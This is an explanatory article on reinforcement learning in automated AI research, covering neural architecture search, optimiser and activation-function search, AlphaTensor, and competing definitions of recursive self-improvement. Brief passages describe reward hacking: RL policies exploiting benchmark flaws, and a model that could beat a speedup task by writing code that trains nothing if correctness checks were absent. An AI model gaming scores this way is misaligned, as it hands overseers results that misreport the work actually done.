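# Reinforcement learning in automated AI research, and what it implies for recursive improvement

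## What it means to automate AI research with reinforcement learning

Automating AI research means giving AI research and development tasks to AI systems, in part or in whole. Engineers have used reinforcement learning (RL), a way of training by trial and error, to design neural networks and chip layouts. Researchers have had machines invent new RL methods, and AI companies now use RL to train the language models that write much of their code and run many of their experiments. Because better AI may do better AI research, people have long asked how fast AI could improve this way. A separate question is what kind of AI the process would produce.

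### Learning from a score

The central part of an RL system is its policy, a learned rule that chooses actions and is usually a neural network. An action or series of actions earns a reward, which is a number that scores the outcome. Training adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring actions more likely, without anyone supplying the right answer.

Suppose a policy must choose between a narrow and a wide network for recognising handwritten digits, and it starts by choosing each half the time. The reward is the share of test images that the chosen network gets right after training, which is 0.60 for the narrow network and 0.90 for the wide one. A common form of RL compares each reward with a running average, here 0.75. The wide network's reward is above the average, so each time the policy tries it, the update makes that choice more likely. Trying the narrow network also shifts the policy towards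 the wide one, because a below-average reward makes the narrow choice less likely. After a few dozen tries, the policy picks the wide network more than nine times in ten.

In symbols, each adjustable number θ in the policy changes by α(r − b) ∂log π(a)/∂θ, where r is the reward, b is the running average, π(a) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, and α is the step size. If a single θ sets the log-odds of picking the wide network and α is 4, the first try raises the probability of picking it from 50 to about 57 per cent.

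Real policies usually make many choices in sequence. A language model fixing a bug may take hundreds of actions (opening files, editing lines, running the program) before a test passes or fails, and the single reward at the end is the only feedback on all of them.

The update formula does not use the reason the wide network did better, so the scorer can be anything that returns a number, such as a timing run, a unit test or a proof checker. Researchers call the output of such an automatic check a verifiable reward. The drawback is that every score requires a trial. A digit recogniser trains in minutes, but a frontier language model takes months, and nobody can train a few dozen of them to settle one design choice.

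### Which steps of research have a score

AI research has roughly five steps: choosing a question, proposing a design, writing the code, running the experiment and judging the result. Researchers can apply RL to any step whose outcome they can score, and some steps are much easier to score than others.

Code is the easiest to score. *When AI builds itself*, a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives a model a real codebase and a bug report and checks its fix against the project's own tests. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can run experiments by giving it the code and data behind a published paper and asking it to reproduce the results. A proposed design can be scored by training it and measuring how well it performs, as the two digit recognisers were.

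Anthropic also tests every model it releases on a task that joins several of these steps. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can without failing the original correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, which Anthropic calls a miniature version of an experimental research loop. Without the checks, Claude could get the best time by writing code that trains nothing. Anthropic uses the test to measure its models, but a score of this kind could also serve as an RL reward.

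Judgement is harder to score, though Anthropic has tried. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then decided whether the human or the model had the better idea. The resulting score depends on a model's opinion, and Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the human's choice left room for improvement.

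The choice of a research question can hardly be scored, because it may take years to learn whether the question was worth asking. In one Anthropic project from April 2026, agents designed every experiment in a study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

The supply of scores may limit how far RL can automate AI research. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), calls this the "Evaluation Problem" and counts it among the most plausible practical barriers to AI systems improving AI. Feedback has to grow as quickly as the systems being tested, and strong optimisation tends to find and exploit the flaws in any benchmark. RL is especially exposed to the second problem because it trains a policy towards whatever behaviour earns reward, whether or not that behaviour was intended.

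### Three uses of RL

One use of RL is to search directly for a better component. The policy proposes a component, such as a network layout or a placement of blocks on a chip, and the component's measured performance is the reward. When the search ends, engineers keep the component and can discard the policy. Genewein and colleagues describe neural architecture search (the automated search for network layouts), automated tuning of training settings and AI-assisted hardware design as weak improvement loops that are arguably already at work.

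Automated research can also improve RL itself. Human researchers wrote the update formula above, and a policy might learn faster with a different one. In meta-learning, an inner loop trains a policy with a candidate formula, and an outer loop changes the formula based on how well the policy performs. The result is a better RL method, though the outer loop doesn't have to use RL to find it.

The most important use of reinforcement learning at AI companies today is training a general model that then does research. A company gives a language model tools and rewards it for succeeding at many tasks in coding, mathematics and similar fields. The product is the trained policy itself, which people can use on problems it wasn't trained on, including the search for better components and learning rules.

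For direct search and for improving learning algorithms, RL has serious competitors. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, makes random changes to the better ones and discards the worst; like RL, it needs only a score. Gradient-based meta-learning computes how a small change in the learning procedure would alter the final result. This gives far more information per trial, but works only where the inner process is smooth enough to have derivatives throughout. Genewein and colleagues cite two works for machine-made update rules and architectures, and both used one of these alternatives. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained an optimiser by gradient descent in 2016, and Real and colleagues evolved small learning programs in 2020. Success in automated design therefore can't be credited to RL without comparing it with the alternatives on a similar budget of trials. Even when RL is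 applied to a language model, it deserves only part of the credit, since much of the model's knowledge comes from earlier training on text.

### Good's argument and the recursive loop

Recursive improvement is improvement in AI that increases the capacity to improve AI further, whichever system does the work. The idea goes back to a 1959 lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, in which the mathematician I. J. Good said that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow.

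The version people still cite comes from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concludes that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", in a passage reproduced in Salvaggio (2026), *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

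"Unquestionably" is too strong. The premises support a series of ever better machines, but each gain could be smaller than the last, or take longer to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use economic models to make this objection, arguing that the explosion may not happen if ideas get harder to find or if some scarce input slows the loop.

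AlphaZero, DeepMind's RL program for chess, shogi and Go, is an example of such a loop levelling off. It uses a neural network to guide its search for good moves. The search finds better moves than the network would alone. Training on those moves improves the network, which then guides the next search better. Genewein and colleagues treat this as recursive improvement through data, with the program's design held fixed. They also cite it as a loop that levels off because of diminishing returns, though AlphaZero reached superhuman play before it plateaued.

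The phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) came after Good's paper. Cunningham and colleagues credit the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularizing it from 2001 onward, and plausibly with coining it. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky used it to mean self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, rather than its performance on some task. The strictest form is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code if it first proves that the change is beneficial.

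Most current writers do not limit RSI to a single program working on itself, like a Gödel machine, though the word "self" suggests that limit. Genewein and colleagues use "self" in a purely structural sense, meaning only that the process refers back to itself. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loop can include AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure. On that view, a chip-design tool can be part of a recursive process without changing its own code, if the chips it helps design are used to train its successor.

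The gain has to feed back into later improvements, though, to be recursive. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes between a change that lasts for only one task, a change that persists into later tasks, and a change to the procedure that generates and selects future changes. Only the last is recursive development. A coding agent might, for example, edit its own scaffold (the code, prompts and tools around its language model) and then score higher on a benchmark. That change persists, but it is recursive only if it also improves the agent's later edits.

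### One phrase for three different claims

"Recursive self-improvement" (RSI) can mean partial automation of AI research, full automation, or acceleration that sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues remark that people use the term in several ways, "often inconsistently". Some of the disagreement over whether RSI has begun comes from these different meanings.

In its loosest sense, recursive self-improvement (RSI) means partial automation with some feedback. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2026) applied the term to AI that helps speed up AI research and development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes OpenAI's work similarly, with AI helping to develop more capable AI that can contribute to further advances, while humans set priorities and assess results. By this standard, RSI has been under way in a weak form since the first automated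 searches for neural network architectures.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research work to AI systems, and recursive self-improvement (RSI) for the end point, at which the process needs no human intervention. Anthropic likewise reserves RSI for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet".

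There is a wide range between these two. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction (Fortune, 2026). Its next target, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that can set its own questions and run experiments with less human input. Even that system might fall short of the institute's definition, because it would still need some human input.

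The third claim concerns pace. Cunningham and colleagues set aside the term RSI and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems can keep speeding up progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. In their models, this happens when the combined feedback outweighs diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, so faster progress at an AI company may come from spending on more compute, which would not count as self-sustaining acceleration.

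Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for research to accelerate. A fully automated laboratory could still slow down if each discovery took more experiments than the one before. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole research system and finds that strong feedback is possible with substantial human participation, so long as people evaluate and integrate the machines' contributions efficiently. Anthropic expects compounding acceleration even if Claude never acquires good research taste, because each person would steer far more work than before. It also acknowledges that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. If machines did nine-tenths of the work instantly, the remaining tenth would still limit the overall speedup to a factor of ten. At Anthropic, human review of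 code became a bottleneck once agents were writing most of it.

### How fast, and with what structure

Good's argument made famous the question of how fast automated research would go and whether it would keep accelerating. He was more cautious about what the machines would build. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but machines would build the later ones, and "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" he wrote.

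Automated research might produce a single general model that handles every task, a system of components with different functions that people can train and test separately, or something in between. Eric Drexler has argued that automated research would naturally yield a broad set of specialised AI services, with no need for a general agent at the centre.

A laboratory with very fast automated research could use it to build a thousand narrow tools or one large model, so the speed of the loop does not determine which it builds. The way the research is organised does not determine this either, since hundreds of specialised agents might cooperate to train one general successor, and a single general model might design a system out of many small parts. RL has been used to build both narrow and general systems. Direct search produces a component for one job, whereas the RL that companies now apply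 to language models produces a general model that can do many.

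## Searching for neural network architectures

Neural architecture search is the best-known use of RL as a direct search. It looks for the best number of layers in a network, what each layer should compute, and how the layers should connect. Experts mostly made these choices by trial and error until 2016, when two researchers at Google Brain trained a policy to make them. The method worked and drew a lot of attention, but within three years other researchers had shown that evolutionary search worked about as well and that a properly run random search came close. In the newest work, language models propose the designs.

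### A policy that writes networks

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) builds on the fact that a string of tokens can describe a network. The policy, called the controller, writes that string. It is a small recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory from each step to the next.

In the image experiments, the layers are convolutional, meaning each one slides a set of small filters over the image. For every layer, the controller picks a filter height of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, a filter width from the same list, and 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters. In some runs it also picks the stride, which is how far a filter moves at each step. It makes each choice by sampling from a probability distribution over the options. The choice becomes the controller's next input, so the width can depend on the height. The controller also gives every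 earlier layer a probability of feeding directly into the current one, and samples those connections too. It stops when the description reaches a preset number of layers.

A program then builds the network and trains it on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The reward depends on the network's accuracy on 5,000 validation images held out from training.

Nobody can take the derivative of accuracy with respect to a choice between 3 and 5 pixels, so ordinary gradient descent cannot train the controller. Zoph and Le used REINFORCE, an RL rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992. After the controller has sampled m networks, the rule estimates the gradient of the expected reward J as

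∇J(θ) ≈ (1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) × (Rₖ − b)

Here θ is the controller's weights, aₜ is the t-th choice in the description of network k, Rₖ is that network's reward, and b is the baseline, again the running average of rewards. The update is the same as for the two digit recognisers, but summed over a chain of choices. Subtracting the baseline makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction.

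In an invented example, the controller currently gives each of the four filter heights in the first layer a 25 per cent probability. Network A has filters 3 pixels high and reaches 92 per cent validation accuracy. Network B has filters 7 pixels high and reaches 82 per cent. The baseline is 88 per cent, so R − b is +0.04 for A and −0.06 for B.

The controller holds a raw score for each height and converts the four scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The derivative of log P is then 1 − P for the score of the chosen option and −P for the others. The gradient for the score of height 3 is ½(0.04 × 0.75 + 0.06 × 0.25) = 0.0225, and for height 7 it is ½(−0.04 × 0.25 − 0.06 × 0.75) = −0.0275. Heights 1 and 5, which neither network used, get 0.0025 each. With a step size of 10, the probability of height 3 rises to 31 per cent, that of height 7 falls to 19 per cent, and the other two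 stay at about 25. (In the real controller the scores come out of the recurrent network, so the update changes that network's weights.)

The same +0.04 and −0.06 apply to every other choice in the two descriptions. If A did well despite a poor choice in its fifth layer, the update makes that choice more likely too. Such errors cancel out only over many networks, which is one reason the method needs thousands.

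### What the first searches found

The CIFAR-10 search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). Each network trained for 50 passes through the data. The reward was the cube of its best accuracy in the last five passes, which enlarges the differences between good networks. The controller began with 6-layer networks and added two layers after every 1,600 networks sampled. A later paper by Zoph and other Google researchers gives the running time as 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days, while the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives it as two weeks.

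RL matched good human designers on this benchmark, with some human help at the end. Zoph and Le's best network misclassified 3.65 per cent of the test images. They compared it with DenseNet, a family of networks designed by people. One DenseNet had an error of 3.74 per cent and ran slightly slower. The search itself only reached 4.47 per cent. Zoph and Le lowered the error to 3.65 per cent by adding 40 filters to every layer by hand, which increased the network from 7.1 million to 37.4 million parameters. A newer DenseNet did better, with an error of 3.46 per cent and 25.6 million parameters, although it used a parameter-saving technique that Zoph and Le had not used.

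Their second search designed a recurrent cell, the unit that a recurrent network applies at every step. The cell was meant for predicting the next word in the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. The controller filled in a tree of operations, choosing at each node whether to add or multiply two inputs and which of four functions to apply to the result. This allowed about 6 × 10¹⁶ cells, of which Zoph and Le planned to try 15,000. The best one reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with the previous record of 66.0. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model's prediction is split between at each step, so lower is better. The cell also did well on two tasks it was not designed for, predicting text character by character and translating English into German.

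That record was also beaten by an older design. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) lists a result of 59.5 by Melis and colleagues, who used fewer than half as many parameters. They carefully tuned the training settings of the LSTM, a standard recurrent cell from 1997, and this helped more than switching to the new design.

Bowen Baker and colleagues ran another early RL search, using Q-learning. REINFORCE adjusts the probabilities of choices directly, whereas Q-learning estimates the eventual reward from each possible choice and then mostly takes the choice with the highest estimate. Their search ran on 10 GPUs for 8 to 10 days and found a network with a 6.92 per cent error, according to a table in Pham and colleagues. The error was nearly twice that of the REINFORCE search, but the search used less than a hundredth of the computing.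 This is weak evidence about which RL algorithm is better, because the two teams also gave their policies different layouts to choose from.

### Reusable cells and shared weights

Twelve thousand trials were possible only because CIFAR-10 is small. ImageNet, the benchmark that mattered more to the field, has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, and the images are larger. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues reduced the computation needed by searching for a small building block, called a cell, on CIFAR-10 and stacking more copies of it for ImageNet. The resulting networks are called NASNets.

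Researchers set the overall layout of a NASNet by hand, as a stack of two kinds of cell. A normal cell keeps the size of the image representation the same, and a reduction cell halves its height and width. Each cell consists of five blocks. For each block, the controller picks two inputs, an operation to apply to each (from a list of 13) and a way to combine the results. It therefore makes five choices per block, or 50 for both cells, however deep the final network is.

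The search took four days on 500 GPUs and used a newer RL algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, instead of REINFORCE. The team transferred only the design to ImageNet and trained the weights from scratch. The largest NASNet classified 82.7 per cent of images correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published human design, and used 28 per cent less computation. An unpublished human design had the same accuracy but needed nearly twice the computation. NASNets also improved object detection when engineers added them to an existing detection system. Drexler later used them as an example in his argument about specialised AI services.

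Each trial still meant training a network from scratch, reading off one number and throwing the weights away. In ENAS, a method from Pham and colleagues, each candidate is a choice of which connections to switch on in one large graph. The weights belong to the connections, so candidates that use the same connection share its weights.

The search alternates between training the shared weights and training the controller, keeping one fixed while it updates the other. It trains the weights using candidates sampled from the controller. It trains the controller with REINFORCE, using each candidate's accuracy on a small batch of validation images as the reward. Only the winning candidate is trained from scratch, after the search ends. The search takes less than 16 hours on a single GPU, less than a thousandth of the computing used by the earlier RL searches.

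| Search | RL algorithm | GPUs | Days | Parameters | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Q-learning | 10 | 8–10 | 11.2 million | 6.92% |
| Zoph and Le | REINFORCE | 800 | 14–28 | 37.4 million | 3.65% |
| Zoph and colleagues (NASNet-A) | Proximal policy optimisation | 500 | 4 | 3.3 million | 3.41% |
| Pham and colleagues (ENAS) | REINFORCE with shared weights | 1 | 0.45 | 4.6 million | 3.54% |

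The cell-based networks in the last two rows match the 2016 result with about a tenth of the parameters. But humans came up with both the switch to cells and weight sharing, so these results alone don't show how much of the progress came from RL.

### What RL contributed

Replacing the policy with random choices tests how much RL contributes to the search. Zoph and Le did this for the recurrent cell and found RL clearly better. In the NASNet search, the best network from RL was over one percentage point more accurate than the best from random search with the same amount of computing. Zoph and colleagues noted that this gap was smaller than in Zoph and Le's 2016 work, and took this as a sign that they had constructed their set of possible cells well enough for even random choices to do reasonably well.

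Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, ran the first controlled comparison between RL and evolution. They used the same NASNet cells, training code and hardware for RL, evolution and random search, and ran each method five times, with 20,000 networks per run. Their evolutionary method keeps a population of 100 trained networks. At each step it draws 25 at random, copies the most accurate one, changes a single operation or connection in the copy, trains the result and adds it to the population. It then removes the oldest network, regardless of accuracy. A design therefore stays in the population only if its copies keep scoring well when they are trained again, so one that scored well by luck can't survive for long.

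Evolution reached half of the final accuracy in about half the time RL took. The two ended up about equally accurate, but the evolved networks needed less computation to run. Both beat random search. Real and colleagues had first tuned both methods, trying five settings for evolution and eight learning rates for RL, so neglect of RL doesn't explain the result. They acknowledge that more careful tuning might have put RL ahead, but it would have taken many more experiments. Their best evolved network, AmoebaNet-A, did about as well as NASNet-A on ImageNet at the same size, and set a record of 83.9 per cent when they enlarged it to 469 million parameters.

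Random search looked weaker in these experiments than it is. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) pointed out that earlier comparisons had either tried only a handful of random networks (one in the ENAS paper) or trained every candidate fully. A sensible random search trains many candidates briefly, drops the worst and trains the rest for longer. On the Penn Treebank, a search of this kind covered over 300 random designs in two GPU-days and reached a perplexity of 56.4, against 56.3 in the ENAS paper. On CIFAR-10 its error was 2.85 per cent, against 2.89 for ENAS, with both using stronger data augmentation than the networks in the table.

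Li and Talwalkar then combined random search with ENAS's shared weights, which amounts to ENAS without the RL. The perplexity fell to 55.5, the best any architecture search had achieved on that benchmark. A repeat with different random seeds gave 56.5, so differences of a point or less between methods may be noise. They also could not reproduce the 56.3 from the code the ENAS team first released. Of 12 recent papers on new search methods at the leading machine learning conferences, none included everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

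DARTS, by Hanxiao Liu and colleagues, is an alternative to RL that does not use sampling. During the search, each connection computes a weighted mixture of all the candidate operations. Small changes in the mixing weights produce small changes in the error, so gradient descent can adjust the weights directly. At the end, DARTS keeps the operation with the largest weight on each connection. It reached a perplexity of 55.7 in about two GPU-days. Because the mixture has to hold every operation in memory at once, DARTS searches with a smaller network than the one it finally builds.

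These results are fairly consistent. Both the NASNet team and Real's team found that learning from the scores helps when every candidate gets the same full trial. The gain is about one percentage point, evolution achieves it more simply than RL, and a way of testing candidates that takes less compute can make up for not learning from the scores. Many researchers first took architecture search seriously because of RL, and Google researchers applied the same approach to optimisers and chip layouts. But nothing in the evidence suggests that RL was necessary for finding network layouts.

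### Human menus and small tests

All of these methods searched among options that people had written down. The NASNet team collected its 13 operations from the literature on image networks, and chose by hand how the cells stack and how many to use. Zoph and Le decided where to put the pooling layers, which shrink the image representation. A search of this kind can find a better arrangement of known parts, but no arrangement of NASNet's convolutions and pooling layers produces attention, the Transformer's central operation. People designed the Transformer in 2017, at the height of this research, and today's language models descend from it.

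A good search space also leaves a clever algorithm little room for improvement, because random choices do well when most of the available cells are decent. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites several studies in which the range of available designs mattered at least as much as the search algorithm. The obvious remedy is a far larger search space. Real and others (2020) evolved learning programs from one made up of basic mathematical operations, but this took an amount of computing that Jeong and colleagues call prohibitive.

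The other limit was how well the score predicted performance on the real task. Researchers could run thousands of trials only by using small networks, small datasets and short training runs, and rankings from such tests may not hold on the real task. Li and Talwalkar trained four recurrent cells for increasingly long periods. After 300 passes through the data, one of their random designs was tied for second place and the DARTS cell was last, but after 3,600 passes the DARTS cell was second and the random design was last. Shared weights make the ranking even less reliable, because they reflect the training of many different candidates at once.

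### Language models as designers

Language models have loosened the first limit. A language model can write a new layer as ordinary program code, so it isn't confined to a list of 13 operations. It has also been trained on much of the published research, whereas the 2016 controller started from random weights.

Much of this work concerns linear attention. Standard attention compares every word with every earlier word, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention replaces those comparisons with a fixed-size memory, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length, but details from earlier in the text are harder to retrieve. How best to write to and read from that memory is an open design problem.

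In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) present ASI-ARCH, a system in which language models search for architectures in a loop. One model proposes a change to an earlier design and writes the code, a second runs the training and fixes bugs, and a third analyses the result for the next round. Each design's score averages its training loss, its benchmark results and a rating from another language model. The system ran 1,773 experiments on networks of 20 million parameters. About 150 of the designs were then tested at 340 million parameters, and the best five at 1.3 billion.

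The best of the five designs scored 0.97 percentage points higher on average than DeltaNet, the human design the search started from. Mamba2, another strong human design, scored 0.34 points higher than DeltaNet. The comparison favoured the new designs because it gave every network the same amount of text rather than the same amount of computing. In a speed test, all five trained 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet, and they used 1.4 to 2 times the memory. Their average gain was 0.77 points on benchmarks that had guided the search and 0.29 on those that had not.

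Xu and colleagues also asked a language model to trace where the ideas behind each design came from. It attributed about half to the human literature, which the team had summarised for the system, and most of the rest to lessons from earlier experiments. It classed only 10 per cent as original, and 7 per cent of the ideas in the 105 best designs. The classification is a model's judgement, but it fits the designs, most of which rearrange familiar gates and convolutions even though the system could write any code.

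*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) used a team of 16 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each agent had a briefing in a different field, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems, and kept private notes alongside a shared record of results. In 80 rounds the team trained 63 candidates at 150 million parameters, far fewer than the 12,800 networks Zoph and Le needed.

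The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, began as a response to a failed revision. Earlier agents had added a second, simpler memory to the starting design to hold context that is useful for any query. One revision updated the main memory first, which improved word prediction but made reasoning and retrieval worse. Another agent responded to that trade-off by reversing the order, so that the simple memory absorbs as much of the prediction error as it can and the main memory handles the rest.

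Liu and colleagues gave every design the same amount of computing, which makes their comparison fairer than Xu's. At 1.3 billion parameters, Context-First DeltaNet beat the human-designed starting point in every category. On common-sense reasoning it scored 54.5 per cent against 52.7. But on a test of retrieving facts hidden in long text, its lead shrank from 4 points at 150 million parameters to 0.4 at 1.3 billion. When they reran the search without the specialist briefings, the best design improved on the starting point by only about half as much, by the search's own measure. They ran each version only once, so some of that difference could be luck.

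Other agents have searched at an even smaller scale and extrapolated further. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave 11 agents 24 hours to test designs with a few million parameters, then scaled up the best to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion. On a set of tasks, the agents' two best designs at 1 billion parameters were 2.4 and 3.8 per cent more accurate than Llama 3.2, a human-designed model from Meta. Agents in the same project also had to write new attention mechanisms from scratch, and these fell short of the best human designs by no more than 3 per cent on two long-text tasks.

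Conventional search is still useful alongside language models. Jeong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 design a network for each of 17 small tasks, then mark up to 20 places where a part could be swapped, with up to eight alternatives for each. People had previously defined these options. An ordinary search, by default the evolutionary method of Real and colleagues, then looked for the best combination. The language model improved its designs quickly at first but soon stopped making progress, and switching to evolution at that point improved them further. On one task, classifying images projected onto a sphere, evolution cut the error of the model's design from 45.1 to 38.7 per cent. The full system beat all published results on 11 of the 17 tasks.

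RL no longer runs the search in the systems of Xu, Jeong and Liu. The closest thing to it is the rule that decides which of Liu's 16 agents goes next. The rule favours agents whose recent ideas raised the team's best score, and adds a bonus for agents that have had few turns. AI companies now use RL before the search, when training the language models that make the proposals.

Many tests are still small. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition*, a 2026 paper on agents that design image networks, still scores them on CIFAR-10, as Zoph and Le did ten years earlier. The largest tests in this line of work are in *Composer* (Acun et al., 2026), whose search framework produced designs of up to 8 billion parameters and served as a baseline for Pepe and colleagues. The agents' own designs have reached between 1 and 3 billion parameters, far below the size of a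 frontier model. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report that any frontier model uses what their agents found. Companies rarely publish the architectures of their strongest models, so one of these models could be using a machine-made design without outsiders knowing.

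## Searching for optimisers, algorithms and chip layouts

Besides network layouts, AI progress depends on optimisers, which turn gradients into changes to a network's weights during training, and on fast basic routines and fast chips. From 2017 onwards, researchers applied the same loop of proposing and scoring to all three. Most of the early searches used RL, and engineers adopted some of the results. AlphaEvolve, Google's main system of this kind since 2025, instead uses evolutionary search, with a language model making the proposals.

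### Optimisers and activation functions

Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller like Zoph and Le's to write the formula for an optimiser. The controller makes five choices at a time: two quantities, such as the gradient g or its running average m, a function to apply to each, and an operation to combine the results. The combined expression is either the finished rule or an input for the next group of choices. A typical search space contained between a million and 100 billion possible rules.

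A program scored each rule by using it to train a two-layer image network on CIFAR-10 for five passes through the data. The reward was the network's accuracy on 5,000 validation images. Each trial took less than ten minutes, and a search usually finished within a day on 100 ordinary processors.

Many of the controller's formulas contained sign(g) × sign(m), which is +1 when the gradient g has the same sign as its recent average m and −1 when the signs differ. One rule, PowerSign, multiplies the gradient by e raised to that number. A gradient of 0.10 becomes 0.27 if the signs agree and 0.04 if they differ, so weights move further when the gradient's direction is consistent.

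A version of PowerSign raised a small NASNet's accuracy on ImageNet from 73.5 to 73.9 per cent, and PowerSign also improved a Google translation system. On the Penn Treebank it did worse than Adam, the usual optimiser, with a perplexity of 64.8 against 63.3, though the team had first tuned the settings with Adam. Google added PowerSign to its TensorFlow library, but Adam and its variants remained the standard. Lion, an optimiser that Google used in its search advertising, came from an evolutionary search that Xiangning Chen and colleagues published in 2023.

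The search for activation functions had more influence. An activation function is the simple function that each artificial neuron applies to its summed input. The default in 2017 was ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, again had a policy assemble formulas from a list of parts and rewarded it with the validation accuracy of a small network. The best formula was Swish:

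f(x) = x × σ(βx), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

When β is 1, Swish maps an input of 2 to 1.76 and an input of −1 to −0.27. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 percentage points on a small NASNet and by 0.6 on a larger human-designed network. Researchers had earlier gained 1.3 points from a year of redesigning networks in the same family as the larger one. Many open language models, including Meta's Llama series, now use Swish.

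*Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) calls Swish the first activation function to come from an automated search. But Ramachandran and colleagues, who ran the search, acknowledge that the most common version, with β set to 1, is the same function Stefan Elfwing and colleagues had proposed earlier. Finding Swish probably didn't require RL either. The team used RL only for spaces of around 10¹² formulas and tried every formula in the smaller spaces, and Swish is short enough to be in one of those.

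### Matrix multiplication as a game

Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices A and B takes eight multiplications, two for each entry of the answer C. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁
m₃ = a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂)
m₄ = a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁)
m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂
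m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The entries of C are then c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅, c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄ and c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆. For example, c₁₂ expands to a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The middle terms cancel and leave a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is correct. The scheme saves a multiplication because most of the products are used in more than one entry. It also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so a 4×4 multiplication takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

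AlphaTensor, which Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, treats the search for such schemes as a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional grid of numbers, or tensor, with one position for every combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of C. A position holds 1 if the product of its A and B entries is one of the terms added to form its C entry, and 0 otherwise. For 2×2 matrices, the board therefore starts with eight 1s.

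A move is one multiplication. The player chooses a combination of A's entries, a combination of B's entries, and the entries of C that receive the product, and the program subtracts the result from the board. The game ends when every place holds 0. The player loses one point per move, so the scheme with the fewest multiplications scores best.

Suppose the player opens with m₃. This clears the 1 for a₁₁b₁₂ in c₁₂ but adds three unwanted terms that later moves must cancel, so the number of non-zero places rises from eight to ten. A player who always took the largest immediate gain would clear one place at a time and need eight moves. Finding Strassen's seven-move solution requires looking ahead, which AlphaTensor does by combining a neural network with tree search, as AlphaZero does. Each coefficient in a move is an integer from −2 to 2, so the 4×4 board has 5⁴⁸ possible moves, more than 10³³.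 The search therefore considers only a sample that the network suggests.

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, so it can't be used to train neural networks. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor cut the multiplications needed for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. Fawzi's team also added measured running time to the reward. The resulting schemes multiplied large matrices 10 to 20 per cent faster than the usual methods on the chips they were tuned for.

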